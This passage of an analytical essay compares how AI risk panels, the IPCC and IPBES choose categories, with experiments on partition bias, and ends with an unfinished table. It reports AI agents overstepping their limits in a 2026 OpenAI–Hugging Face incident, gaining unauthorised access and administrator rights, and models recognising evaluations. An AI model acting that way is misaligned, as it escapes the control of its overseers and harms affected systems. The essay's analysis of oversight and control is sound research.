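Forecasters can also say what evidence would change their minds. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, experts in AI forecasting gave a 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Superforecasters, who are skilled at predicting events in many fields, gave it 8%. They said their estimate would rise to 18% if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Evaluators can test for that, so a panel could tell governments which result to watch for.

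### Who decides the text

AI panels give governments less influence over the text than some older scientific bodies do. The table also includes two UN-linked bodies that Pouget and colleagues discuss as models: IPBES, which assesses biodiversity, and UNSCEAR, which studies atomic radiation.

| Body | Who controls the text | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | The writing team, with the chair ultimately responsible | Nominate experts who comment on a draft |
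| UN Panel | 40 members, by broad consensus | Appoint the members |
| IPCC | Scientists write the full report | Help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary line by line |
| IPBES | Experts write the full report | Set the scope and approve the summary in less detail |
| UNSCEAR | A committee of scientists | Provide data and review drafts, but do not approve them |

For the *International AI Safety Report*, outside specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the national nominees, senior advisers, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers adopt comments "where appropriate". This process is quick because the team can settle disputes without a vote of governments, but readers cannot see which objections it rejected. The 2024 interim edition was more open about objections, as Ireland's representative published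 a short dissent calling the general tone "excessively negative".

The UN Panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. Its disclaimer calls the agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". Not requiring members to agree on everything helped 40 people finish quickly. But readers can't tell whether two members or fifteen objected to a sentence, even though the Panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements. A short note of dissent next to each disputed finding would solve this problem.

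Consensus can also make a text vaguer, since sentences that blame somebody are the easiest to drop. Salvaggio sees the Panel's definition of AI as an attempt at neutrality that is itself political. Still, the Panel agreed to name design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm, in a passage Salvaggio quotes with approval.

The Panel's rules are less settled than those of older bodies. Oweke notes that the founding resolution did not specify how the Panel should set its procedures, whereas at the IPCC and IPBES all member states decide on them together. Governments wanted to limit the UN to administrative support and did not want its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, but the *Preliminary Report* lists the head of that office as the secretariat's coordinator. As a safeguard, the staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content.

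At the IPCC, representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later. But Pouget and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes five to seven years, so a cycle that began when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would still be running. Negotiation can also weaken the findings, and critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

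Line-by-line approval is therefore a poor fit for findings about AI capabilities. Governments could instead approve the list of questions and let scientists answer them, which would give governments some influence without slowing the research. Independence does not guarantee political acceptance either. No government can edit the UN Panel's findings, but the United States still voted against the Panel's members.

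### Two assessments instead of one

Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single process could be fast, scientifically rigorous and acceptable to all governments. After a workshop in July 2024, they proposed two processes instead.

The UN would run a broad assessment of AI's risks and benefits over several years. Governments would help write it, much as they do at the IPCC, because negotiating the text also builds relationships and a willingness to act. Separately, independent scientists would publish a report at least once a year, only on the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse the questions it addresses but would not edit its findings. The two groups could share advisers and observers, but each could publish without waiting for the other.

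The independent report would need a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues compared three candidates:

- The network of national AI safety institutes has technical expertise, but represents a small and mostly wealthy group of countries.
- The OECD has long experience with annual expert reports, but China is not a member.
- The International Science Council is independent and globally inclusive, but often gets its money project by project.

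The UN Panel that governments then created is independent of them and reports every year, so it resembles the proposed scientific report more than the proposed UN process. The *International AI Safety Report* continues alongside it, and governments cannot negotiate the findings of either.

Pouget and colleagues warned that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the content on AI risks and fail to gain political legitimacy. American opposition supports the concern about legitimacy, although the United States might have rejected an intergovernmental process as well. The concern about diluted content looks less justified so far, since the Panel devoted its first brief to loss of control. It could hardly have published that brief within months if governments had needed to approve each line.

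### Four ways to collect and analyse risk data

Fournier-Tombs's article in The Global Observatory addresses the more practical question of who should collect the data and who should analyse them. She finds four models in the UN's earlier work.

| Who collects | Who analyses | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | UN, for the whole world | IPCC | The same standards everywhere | Can overlook local conditions |
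| UN | UN, country by country | Monitoring of food insecurity | Countries are comparable | Needs a lot of money and coordination |
| National bodies | National bodies, then the UN combines the results | Monitoring of epidemics | Uses local knowledge | Quality varies, and reports may be late |
| UN | National bodies | Open-data portals | Anyone can use the data | May produce no shared assessment of risk |

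She expects the UN Panel to begin with the global model and suggests adding national assessments over time. An outside observatory, such as the OECD's or UNESCO's, could do the national assessments for the Panel.

National reporting would work better for some subjects than for others. A police force can count fraud complaints, and an education ministry can survey how schools use chatbots. But most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so their reports would add little about what those models can do.

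None of the four models includes a role for AI companies, which hold much of the relevant data. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries collect test results and usage statistics from companies and remove or combine confidential details before publication. Legal reporting duties could encourage companies to provide accurate information, as could safe harbour rules that protect them from some legal consequences of disclosure. AI safety institutes could serve as these intermediaries, although companies may deal differently with an institute that can also regulate them.

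## What experiments and other expert panels show about categories

A panel's members divide the possibilities into a list before they judge them, however the panel collects its data. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether changing only the list changes people's judgements. It usually does, though the effect is smaller among people who know the subject well.

### Branches missing from a list

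Engineers use fault trees to show how a system can fail, with one branch for each type of cause. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein drew one for a car that won't start. It had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would cause. Some saw the whole tree, and others saw it with three branches missing.

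Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the missing causes to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results:

| Group and missing branches | "All other problems", full tree | Correct share with branches missing | Share they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
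| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches people could still see. In the first group of students, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as the students. The mechanics did move more of the missing share to "all other problems", about 41% compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. But only 29 mechanics took part, so the difference is uncertain.

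In a follow-up experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the reason. An incomplete list in a risk report could therefore make the total danger look smaller. A branch also seemed more important when Fischhoff and colleagues split it into two. Adding detail within the branches had only small effects.

### Unpacking a possibility into parts

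Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for a description. Naming the parts of H reminds people of things they had overlooked and draws attention to the rest, so s(H) rises.

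In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, 120 Stanford students estimated the probabilities of various causes of death. They gave "natural causes" 58% on average, but their estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. The students may have taken the mention of a cause as a hint that it was common. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%, even though people had no reason to take a digit from their own telephone number as a hint about family size.

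Doctors do the same. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last category 50%. The other half had a list that also named appendicitis and two more conditions. They gave those three conditions and "none of the above" a total of 69%, and gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

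Later research has limited the theory in two ways. It predicts that when there are only two possibilities, the estimates will add up to 100%. They came to 99% when Redelmeier and colleagues asked Toronto medical students about a patient's survival or death in hospital. But *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reported totals above and below 100%. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues showed that unpacking can lower an estimate if the examples are untypical. Naming a few uncommon diseases made death from disease seem less likely. A report that illustrates a category with far-fetched cases could therefore make it seem less likely.

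### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed another cause. People seem to start by giving every listed category the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Fox and Clemen found this pattern in five studies, both when the categories were separate events and when they were numerical ranges. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it, though their field includes asking others for probabilities. Fox and Clemen concluded that forgotten causes, unclear categories and hints from the researcher could not fully explain the results.

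The wording of a question can by itself change the probability people start from. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week may think of two outcomes and start from 1/2, while people asked which day will be the hottest may think of seven and start from 1/7. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich reported this effect in 2003, in studies with small samples. Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of those studies with 603 Americans in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*.

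Most of the effects reappeared but were smaller. The average estimate for Sunday was 32% with the first wording and 27% with the second. In a question about a job applicant, the averages were 60% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 48% when it suggested ten candidates. The wording made no clear difference in a question about which of 30 companies' shares would rise most.

Ding and Feldman did not reproduce the effect on decisions either. In the original study, 23% of people chose a gamble over a sure payment when the wording suggested two outcomes, compared with 11% when it suggested many. In their replication, the figures were 21% and 24%. They call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records it as mixed. The wording probably does affect people's estimates, but it is much less certain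 that it affects their choices.

*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that the bias persists when people give ranges instead of single numbers. The bias also persists when money is at stake: Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* describes an analysis of 6.3 million horse-race starts in which bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses were running.

### An example with three risk categories

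Suppose a panel asks experts which type of AI risk will cause the most harm over the next ten years. The experts divide 100% among misuse, malfunctions and social effects. The panel then splits misuse into fraud, cyberattacks and weapons, and asks the question again with the resulting five categories.

An expert who knows nothing gives each category an equal share. Misuse gets 1/3 from the first list and 3/5 from the second, although the risks are identical. Most experts know something, so their answers should fall between these figures and their real beliefs. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model such answers as a weighted mix of the two. For a group of k categories out of n, the stated share is

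stated share = (1 − w) × real belief + w × k/n

where w is the strength of the pull. If the experts really believe that misuse has a one-third chance of causing the most harm, the results are:

| Strength of the pull (w) | Misuse, three categories | Misuse, five categories | Each of the other two, five categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 47% | 27% |
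| 1 | 33% | 60% | 20% |

A panel can measure this pull by giving each list to a randomly chosen half of its experts. In this model, the gap between the two results is w × (3/5 − 1/3), whatever the experts believe. A gap of 13 percentage points therefore means that w is about 0.5, and the panel can use this value to correct both sets of answers. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) develops a correction that also allows for the influence of an expert's earlier answers.

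The pull is likely to be strongest for risks that experts know least about. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* explains this by treating a judgement as a starting assumption combined with a few examples from memory. The assumption matters more when there are fewer examples. A panel's judgements are therefore likely to be more distorted for loss of control than for online fraud.

### The biodiversity panel's dispute over a name

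Governments also argue about categories when nobody is estimating probabilities. IPBES, the biodiversity panel, needed a conceptual framework before it could begin its assessments. Much of the early discussion used the term "ecosystem services", meaning the benefits people get from nature, such as pollination and clean water. A large international assessment had made the term standard in 2005. Bolivia objected that the term presents nature as a supplier to the economy and wanted the framework to recognise Mother Earth.

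In December 2013, member governments agreed on a diagram with six linked elements: nature, its benefits to people, human assets such as buildings and knowledge, institutions and other indirect causes of change, direct causes such as pollution, and a good quality of life. The diagram groups terms from different traditions, such as "ecosystem services" and "nature's gifts", under the same broad headings, so governments could agree on the structure without agreeing on what nature is.

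By 2017 IPBES had replaced "benefits" with "nature's contributions to people". The ecologist Sandra Díaz and colleagues defended the new term in *Science* in 2018, arguing that research on ecosystem services relied too heavily on ecology and economics and had left out much of the social sciences and indigenous knowledge. The new term covers harm from nature, such as disease, as well as benefits. The 2005 assessment had a separate class for cultural services, but Díaz and colleagues treated culture as something that affects every contribution. Food, for instance, can also be part of a people's identity.

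Leon Braat, then editor of the journal *Ecosystem Services*, replied that his field had already covered most of this. Other critics worried that a new name would confuse governments that had only recently begun to use the old one. Researchers could have studied almost all of the same things under the old term, but the change mattered to people whose knowledge IPBES needed and who did not think of a river as providing a service.

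The more detailed categories affected a headline finding. In 2019 IPBES reported that 14 of 18 categories of contributions had declined since 1970, while the production of food, energy and materials had increased. Ten of the 18 categories concern regulation, such as pollination and air quality, and only four concern material goods. If IPBES had split each of the three growing categories into three, it would have reported declines in 14 of 24, or 58% instead of 78%, from the same data. The decline is real, but the fraction depends partly on how finely IPBES divided each group.

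### The IPCC's reasons for concern

In the 1992 climate convention, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not define the word. Scientists could not settle its meaning alone, because it depends on which losses people are willing to accept. In its 2001 report the IPCC therefore sorted the evidence into five "reasons for concern":

- unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs
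- extreme weather events
- the distribution of impacts between regions and groups
- total impacts on the world
- large, possibly irreversible events, such as the collapse of an ice sheet

A diagram shows each reason as a column whose colours change as the risk rises with global temperature. Readers can decide which column matters most to them.

This grouping showed losses that a single total would have hidden. In 2001 the IPCC expected a small amount of warming to have mixed economic effects in rich countries but to cause losses in many poor ones. A world total could have been close to zero, but a separate column for distribution let readers see who would lose. Coral reefs also had their own place, although much of their value has no market price.

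The categories have stayed the same since then, so readers can follow how scientists' judgement has changed. In 2014 the IPCC placed high risk from large, irreversible events at about 4°C of warming. In 2018 it lowered this to 2.5°C, mainly because of new research on the West Antarctic ice sheet.

The diagram still depends on expert judgement, because authors decide where each colour begins. The 2007 report left it out after several governments objected, and its authors published an updated version in a journal in 2009. But the format has an advantage over shares of 100%, because each column has its own scale and adding a sixth would not automatically lower the other five.

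### Are expert categories political?

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, argues that societies shape knowledge and social order together, a process she calls co-production. In her view, experts' descriptions of the world are already political because they include ideas about who is responsible and what needs control. One of her examples is genetic engineering, where American and British regulators took different approaches to the same biology. American regulators mainly looked at the finished product, so a modified tomato could count as an ordinary tomato if it had the same properties. British regulators paid more attention to the process, which made genetic modification itself a reason for scrutiny.

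In *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature*, Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex argues that governments press experts for a single answer even when the result depends on assumptions that reasonable people dispute. For example, published estimates of the harm from different energy sources vary so much that they could justify very different rankings. Stirling wants panels to present several answers and state which assumptions lead to each. A minister would then have to defend the choice openly instead of attributing it to "the science".

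These arguments fit some of the AI categories well. Placing loss of control under malfunctions suggests that engineers should fix it, while placing it beside weapons of mass destruction suggests a role for security agencies. But a category that has a political effect may have been chosen for other reasons, such as because it matches the available data or because an earlier report used it.

The best reply to Jasanoff and Stirling is that people need shared categories to compare findings or agree on them. Countries can compare deaths from heart disease because doctors around the world use the International Classification of Diseases. Its categories include many debatable choices, but if every country made its own, nobody could tell whether the figures differed because of people's health or because of how deaths were classified. When the classification changes, statisticians code a sample of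 death certificates under both versions to work out how much of an apparent rise or fall comes from the new categories.

*Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* points out that experts often divide the same problem differently, and that forcing them to use the same categories can make their estimates less informative. A specialist in power grids may have a clear view of attacks on substations but only a vague one of "cyber risk". A panel can let such specialists use their own categories first, then convert the results to the shared ones. It can also follow Stirling's advice for the few findings that depend on the grouping, and present the others in a single scheme to keep the report readable.

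### How much of this applies to AI panels?

The AI panels mostly write prose and assign few probabilities, so the example with three and five categories does not describe how they work, and they can state that a long chapter covers a minor risk. Their members also know the subject well and can discuss it for months, which participants in these experiments could not do. The effect on a panel's own conclusions is therefore probably smaller than in the experiments.

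Readers are more exposed to the effect of how categories are divided. The OECD gives no probabilities for its four scenarios of AI progress, so a reader with no other information may give each a 25% chance, which puts 50% on the two in which progress stalls or slows. If the OECD had split its scenario of accelerating progress into two, the same reader would give the stalled and slowed scenarios a combined 40%. Roughly ranking the scenarios by likelihood would reduce this problem, even without percentages.

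A list in prose can also affect decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students in Toronto the case of a woman with fever and headache. Half read a version that named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, while the others read one that also named four more serious conditions. Both versions stated that many diagnoses were possible. Of the students who read the short version, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who read the long one. This task resembles reading a risk report more than estimating probabilities does, although the longer list may have reminded some students of conditions they had forgotten.

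Headings may influence budgets too. Ding and Feldman describe an experiment in which people choosing sweets from several bowls spread their choices across the bowls, so the grouping affected what they took. One later team failed to reproduce this result and another succeeded. In a separate study, when a list grouped job applicants by a trait such as gender or nationality, people chose a set that was more varied in that trait, as did experienced recruiters. A ministry that funds research on "each of the five risk areas" could make the same mistake by giving every area a similar amount, regardless of the evidence.

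Nobody appears to have tested any of this with an AI assessment. Researchers could do so cheaply by giving two groups of officials the same findings under different headings, then asking both to divide a budget among the same list of measures.

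## Comparing reports that used different categories

Without such an experiment, readers can still compare published reports that overlapping groups of people wrote using different categories. This is weaker evidence, because the mandate and the available research changed along with the categories. Two useful comparisons come from 2025 and 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope between its first and second editions. Five months after the second edition, the report's chair presented a much broader report as co-chair of the UN Panel.

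### What the second edition left out

Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright from the 2026 edition. The 2025 edition also had sections on market concentration and on the gap between countries in AI research, and the 2026 edition has no equivalent of either. India's technology minister still lists "concentration of power" among the report's subjects in his foreword, although no section has that heading.

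The conclusions on these subjects disappeared too. According to e-mc2.gr's press summary, *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, the first edition warned that data centres' use of water for cooling could become a "substantial threat to the environment and the human right to water". It also noted that data on environmental effects were scarce. The second edition omits the warning about water, though nobody had shown it to be wrong.

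Bengio and colleagues wanted to leave broader subjects to assessments such as the UN Panel's and concentrate on the areas that scientists understand least. They also cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments stressed that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. But the declaration also mentions human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so it supports a broad scope about as well as a narrow one.

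There are three objections to this division of labour:

- The UN Panel had not yet met when the second edition appeared in February 2026. For five months, no current report from either group covered the missing subjects.
- The Panel did not take over everything. In July it dealt with bias and privacy in several places, but described environmental impacts only briefly and without figures. It mentioned copyright in passing, as one of several legal frameworks that may have to adapt. Copyright therefore has no section in either report.
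- The term "emerging risks" does not fully explain the selection. Scams and sexual deepfakes don't require the most capable models, and neither do AI companions, yet all three stayed in.

The authors could reply that no team can cover everything, and that the second edition added forecasts and scenarios for the subjects it kept.

Narrowing the scope removed some conclusions, but does not seem to have changed the main conclusion about loss of control. The first and second editions defined the term in almost the same words, and both concluded that the systems of their time lacked the necessary capabilities.

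### The UN Panel's report beside it

Although Bengio, Ludermir and Schölkopf worked on both 2026 reports, the headings are quite different. The UN Panel presents its main evidence under eight headings. One is about the few companies and countries that develop frontier models, another about uneven coverage of regions and languages, and a third about human rights, including children's rights. None of these subjects has its own section in the report by Bengio and colleagues.

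| Subject | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of AI development | No separate section | Headline finding |
| Languages | A weakness in performance | Headline finding: most languages and cultures remain underserved |
| Children's rights | No separate section | Headline finding |
| Bias | Outside the scope | Covered as an alignment failure and as discrimination |
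| Privacy | Outside the scope | Covered as a human right, with a focus on surveillance |
| Environment | Outside the scope | Growing impacts, described briefly |
| Copyright | Outside the scope | Mentioned in passing |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the capabilities | The risk grows significantly as systems gain more freedom to act |

The Panel reports that a single supplier has at least 80% of the world market at several steps in the supply chain, including AI chip design. Private companies developed 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. These figures on concentration concern power and dependence, so they have no obvious place in a report about malicious use, malfunctions and the effects of widespread deployment.

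Both groups noticed the same problem with languages but categorized it differently. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems do worse in languages that are rare in their training data, and list this with other technical weaknesses. The Panel treats it as exclusion. It gives the example of Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation into Tigrinya has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Someone who reads about a technical weakness may expect the next model to fix it. Readers of the Panel's version are more likely to ask who pays for data in small languages and who tests medical software before a clinic uses it.

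Categories only partly explain these differences. The Panel has a broader remit, and its members include the journalist Maria Ressa and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online. A panel with these members might have written about children and public information under almost any headings.

A report's headline also depends on who chooses it, as three accounts of the same report show. According to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), Ressa said at the launch that risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high". In a United Nations statement, Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Singh Gill emphasised that AI's benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) treated concentration as the main warning.

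### What both groups found

Several findings appear in both reports, although the authors put them under different headings:

- AI capabilities are improving quickly but unevenly, and systems still make basic factual mistakes.
- Tests before release are a poor guide to real use, partly because models increasingly recognise them.
- Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks.
- Employment has fallen among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no overall effect.
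- AI companions have mixed effects. The Panel reports that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term, and both groups describe signs of harm among some users.
- Open-weight models help developers with few resources, but nobody can recall one after its release.

Bengio and colleagues discuss AI companions as a risk to human autonomy, while the Panel discusses them alongside culture and child safety. A finding that appears under such different headings probably doesn't result from either set of categories. It may still be wrong, since the two groups are not independent.

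### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The two groups seem furthest apart on loss of control, mainly because of an incident that took place between their reports. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable" model had broken into Hugging Face's systems (Sherman, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, 2026). Five weeks later, the company published a 38-page account. It had worked with the security company CrowdStrike and two outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research (MLex, *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

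About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the period investigators examined, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The agents gained unauthorised internet access and administrator rights before people stopped them.

### Two definitions of loss of control

In their summary, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the chapter, they write that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They discuss systems that merely behave in unintended ways separately, under reliability. In February 2026 they concluded that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control.

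In its September brief, the UN Panel uses "loss of control" for a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system, according to the Panel's press notice. The situation need not be permanent, and because of the word "or", failing at any one of the three is enough. On a literal reading, an agent that ignores its instructions for a few hours could qualify. The Panel separately refers to "severe" loss of control, which is closer to what Bengio and colleagues mean by "loss of control" alone.

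The two groups also use nearly the same three conditions. In February these were sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that allows harm. Bengio said in September that three similar conditions had come together in the incident. If the February conditions had been fully met, people should have had no clear way to stop the agents. The capability condition must therefore be less demanding in the September statement, requiring that agents can pursue an unwanted goal but not that they can defeat every attempt to regain control.

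### Separating new evidence from new definitions

To separate the two effects, a reader can apply each definition to the evidence from before and after the incident.

| Definition | Evidence up to November 2025 | Evidence up to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No clear path to regaining control | Had not happened, and systems lacked the capabilities | Had not happened, but it is less certain that systems lack the capabilities |
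| People cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system | On a broad reading, had happened in laboratory tests | On a broad reading, had happened for a time in the systems of real companies |

Whether the incident counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. The new evidence matters under both definitions, because it weakens two of the observations behind the February conclusion. Bengio and colleagues had written that researchers saw only rudimentary forms of the relevant behaviour, in specific laboratory settings. The incident happened during training and testing, but it affected real systems, including those of a company that was not running the tests. They had also written that agents reliably fail on longer tasks and lose track of their progress, but agents have since become much better at long tasks.

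The incident does not affect other parts of the February conclusion. Bengio and colleagues expected that a system would also have to keep operating despite attempts to shut it down. The incident does not demonstrate this ability, since people stopped the agents.

The UN Panel's July report makes the effect of the incident easier to judge because it appeared three weeks before OpenAI's announcement. In it, the Panel wrote that the risk of losing control grows significantly as systems gain more freedom to act, and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. Part of the change in tone between February and September therefore came before the incident became public. That earlier change could reflect other new research or different writers.

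The World Internet Conference report, by Qiao and colleagues, allows another comparison because it was written after the incident and cites OpenAI's account of it. It also mentions three cases at Anthropic in which misconfigured test environments let models reach outside systems. Even so, it describes real-world exposure to catastrophic risks as limited and says the conditions that could trigger such risks are not understood well enough. This appears at first to contradict Bengio, who names three conditions and says they have already occurred together.

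The two groups' categories explain most of this difference. New evidence cannot easily explain it, since both groups knew about the incident. Qiao and colleagues place loss of control among the catastrophic and existential risks, whose consequences must be widespread and difficult to reverse. The incident was serious but did not have such consequences, so in their scheme it is a warning about a catastrophe rather than an example of one. The two groups are fairly close on the most severe outcomes. According to the Panel's summary, the brief estimates neither the probability nor the timing of a severe loss of control.

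A minister who compared only the headlines would see three positions: current systems cannot cause loss of control, the risk factors have already come together, and the triggers are poorly understood. Each is defensible under the definitions its report uses. The first also rests on older evidence, so it is the most out of date.

### Do "frontier" and "safety" sideline present harms?

The dispute over present and future harms is older than these reports. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors criticised an open letter that called for a pause in AI training. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers.

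In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a similar objection to the Panel's brief. They ask why the Panel chose this incident for its first brief and why it treated it mainly as a problem of AI agents. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. The agents had a fixed goal, too few legitimate ways to reach it and weakly enforced rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They argue that calling this "misalignment" moves the blame from the company to the model and suggests that the solution is more research instead of legal liability.

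The factual disagreement is smaller than it looks. Bengio and colleagues say that misalignment can arise when developers give a model a goal that is an imperfect substitute for what they want, which is close to the mechanism Tucker and colleagues describe. A company can be at fault for training and securing its agents badly, and the agents can be misaligned as a result. In its press notice, the Panel also accepts part of the criticism by calling overlooked cybersecurity practices the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the incident.

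The choice of words still affects whom readers expect to act. They will think of AI researchers when they read about misalignment, and of courts and regulators when they read about corporate misconduct. According to Tucker and colleagues, the brief discusses liability but points to difficult questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one company to pay. Causation seems easier to establish here than in many other cases, because OpenAI ran the agents and published an account of what they did. The problem of very large losses is harder to dismiss, because a court can't make a company pay more than it has. Liability therefore gives too little protection against the worst outcomes.

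Tucker and colleagues also object to the brief's language. The Panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but later writes that agents "willingly" gave up a reward for the benefit of the group. The critics are right that an agent's written messages are weak evidence of motives. But the security problem doesn't depend on motives, because the agents reached systems they should not have been able to reach.

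Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people to test whether attention to extreme risks draws attention away from present harms. Reading about existential risk from AI made participants more worried about it, but not less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This answers the objection for public opinion, but it is weak evidence about expert reports, where pages and staff are limited and one chapter can replace another, as happened in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*.

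### Does a broad scope dilute urgent warnings?

In 2024, before the UN Panel existed, Pouget and colleagues raised the opposite worry, that a report on everything would bury its most urgent findings. Bengio and colleagues give a milder version of this argument as their reason for concentrating on the frontier.

The Panel's July report offers some support for this. Its section on AI agents includes loss of control as one of nine points, alongside the need for common communication and payment protocols, so readers could miss how different these two problems are. The warning still featured prominently in Global Issues' article on the launch, where the list of main findings begins with the lack of scientific guarantees that agents will follow instructions.

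Rebecca Finlay, who leads the non-profit Partnership on AI, defends a broad and inclusive panel in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026). She compares current AI policy to regulating road safety without speed limits, crash tests or an agreed definition of a car. She wants the UN process to connect separate efforts, including the *International AI Safety Report* and a forthcoming report on AI safety from the global South. A narrow report written mostly for countries that build frontier AI would be less useful to a government whose citizens' main problem with AI is mistranslated medical advice.

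The Panel already publishes a broad annual report alongside short briefs on single subjects, which is a reasonable compromise. Disagreement then shifts to which subjects the briefs should cover. The Panel's first brief, on loss of control, drew the complaint that it favoured frontier risks, while its second was about helping countries build their own AI capacity.

### Three checks, applied to one finding

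Authors can test how much a conclusion depends on their categories before they publish it, and readers can do much the same with the published text:

1. Sort the same evidence under a rival scheme and see whether the conclusion changes.
2. List the relevant facts that have no place in the scheme.
3. Replace the main definition with another reasonable one and see which conclusions survive.

Take the Panel's finding that stopping the incident is no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents.

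Three sources classify the same event differently. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an automatically generated entry in its incident monitor, attributes the event to a malfunction that led to a cyberattack. Sherman treats it as an example of how much the United States and China depend on each other's AI, partly because a Chinese open model helped with the defence. Tucker and colleagues classify it as corporate misconduct.

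Their classification does not overturn the Panel's finding, but it reveals a clear gap in the evidence. The finding does not establish whether the same agents would have stayed inside their test environment if OpenAI had followed basic cybersecurity practice. If they would have, the incident is weaker evidence about future agents than the finding suggests. Researchers could investigate this by testing comparable agents in a well-secured environment with no connection to real systems.

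Comparing reports also involves listing what their categories leave out. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the event probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. An authority that relied only on reports made under those rules might never learn of a similar case. Küsters also points out that many copies of a model shared what they had learned, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a single rogue agent and has no natural place in an assessment that examines one model at a time. Both omissions make the Panel's finding more important, because either could let the next incident go unnoticed.

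Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026) presents a third definition, by Arthur Sidney, who treats human control as a property of institutions. Under his definition, a responsible person or body must receive the relevant information, have the authority and practical means to intervene, and keep that ability as systems and suppliers change.

| Definition of loss of control | Was the incident a loss of control? | Does stopping it show that people can control more capable agents? |
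|---|---|---|
| No clear path to regaining control | No | No |
| People cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system | For a time, on a broad reading | No |
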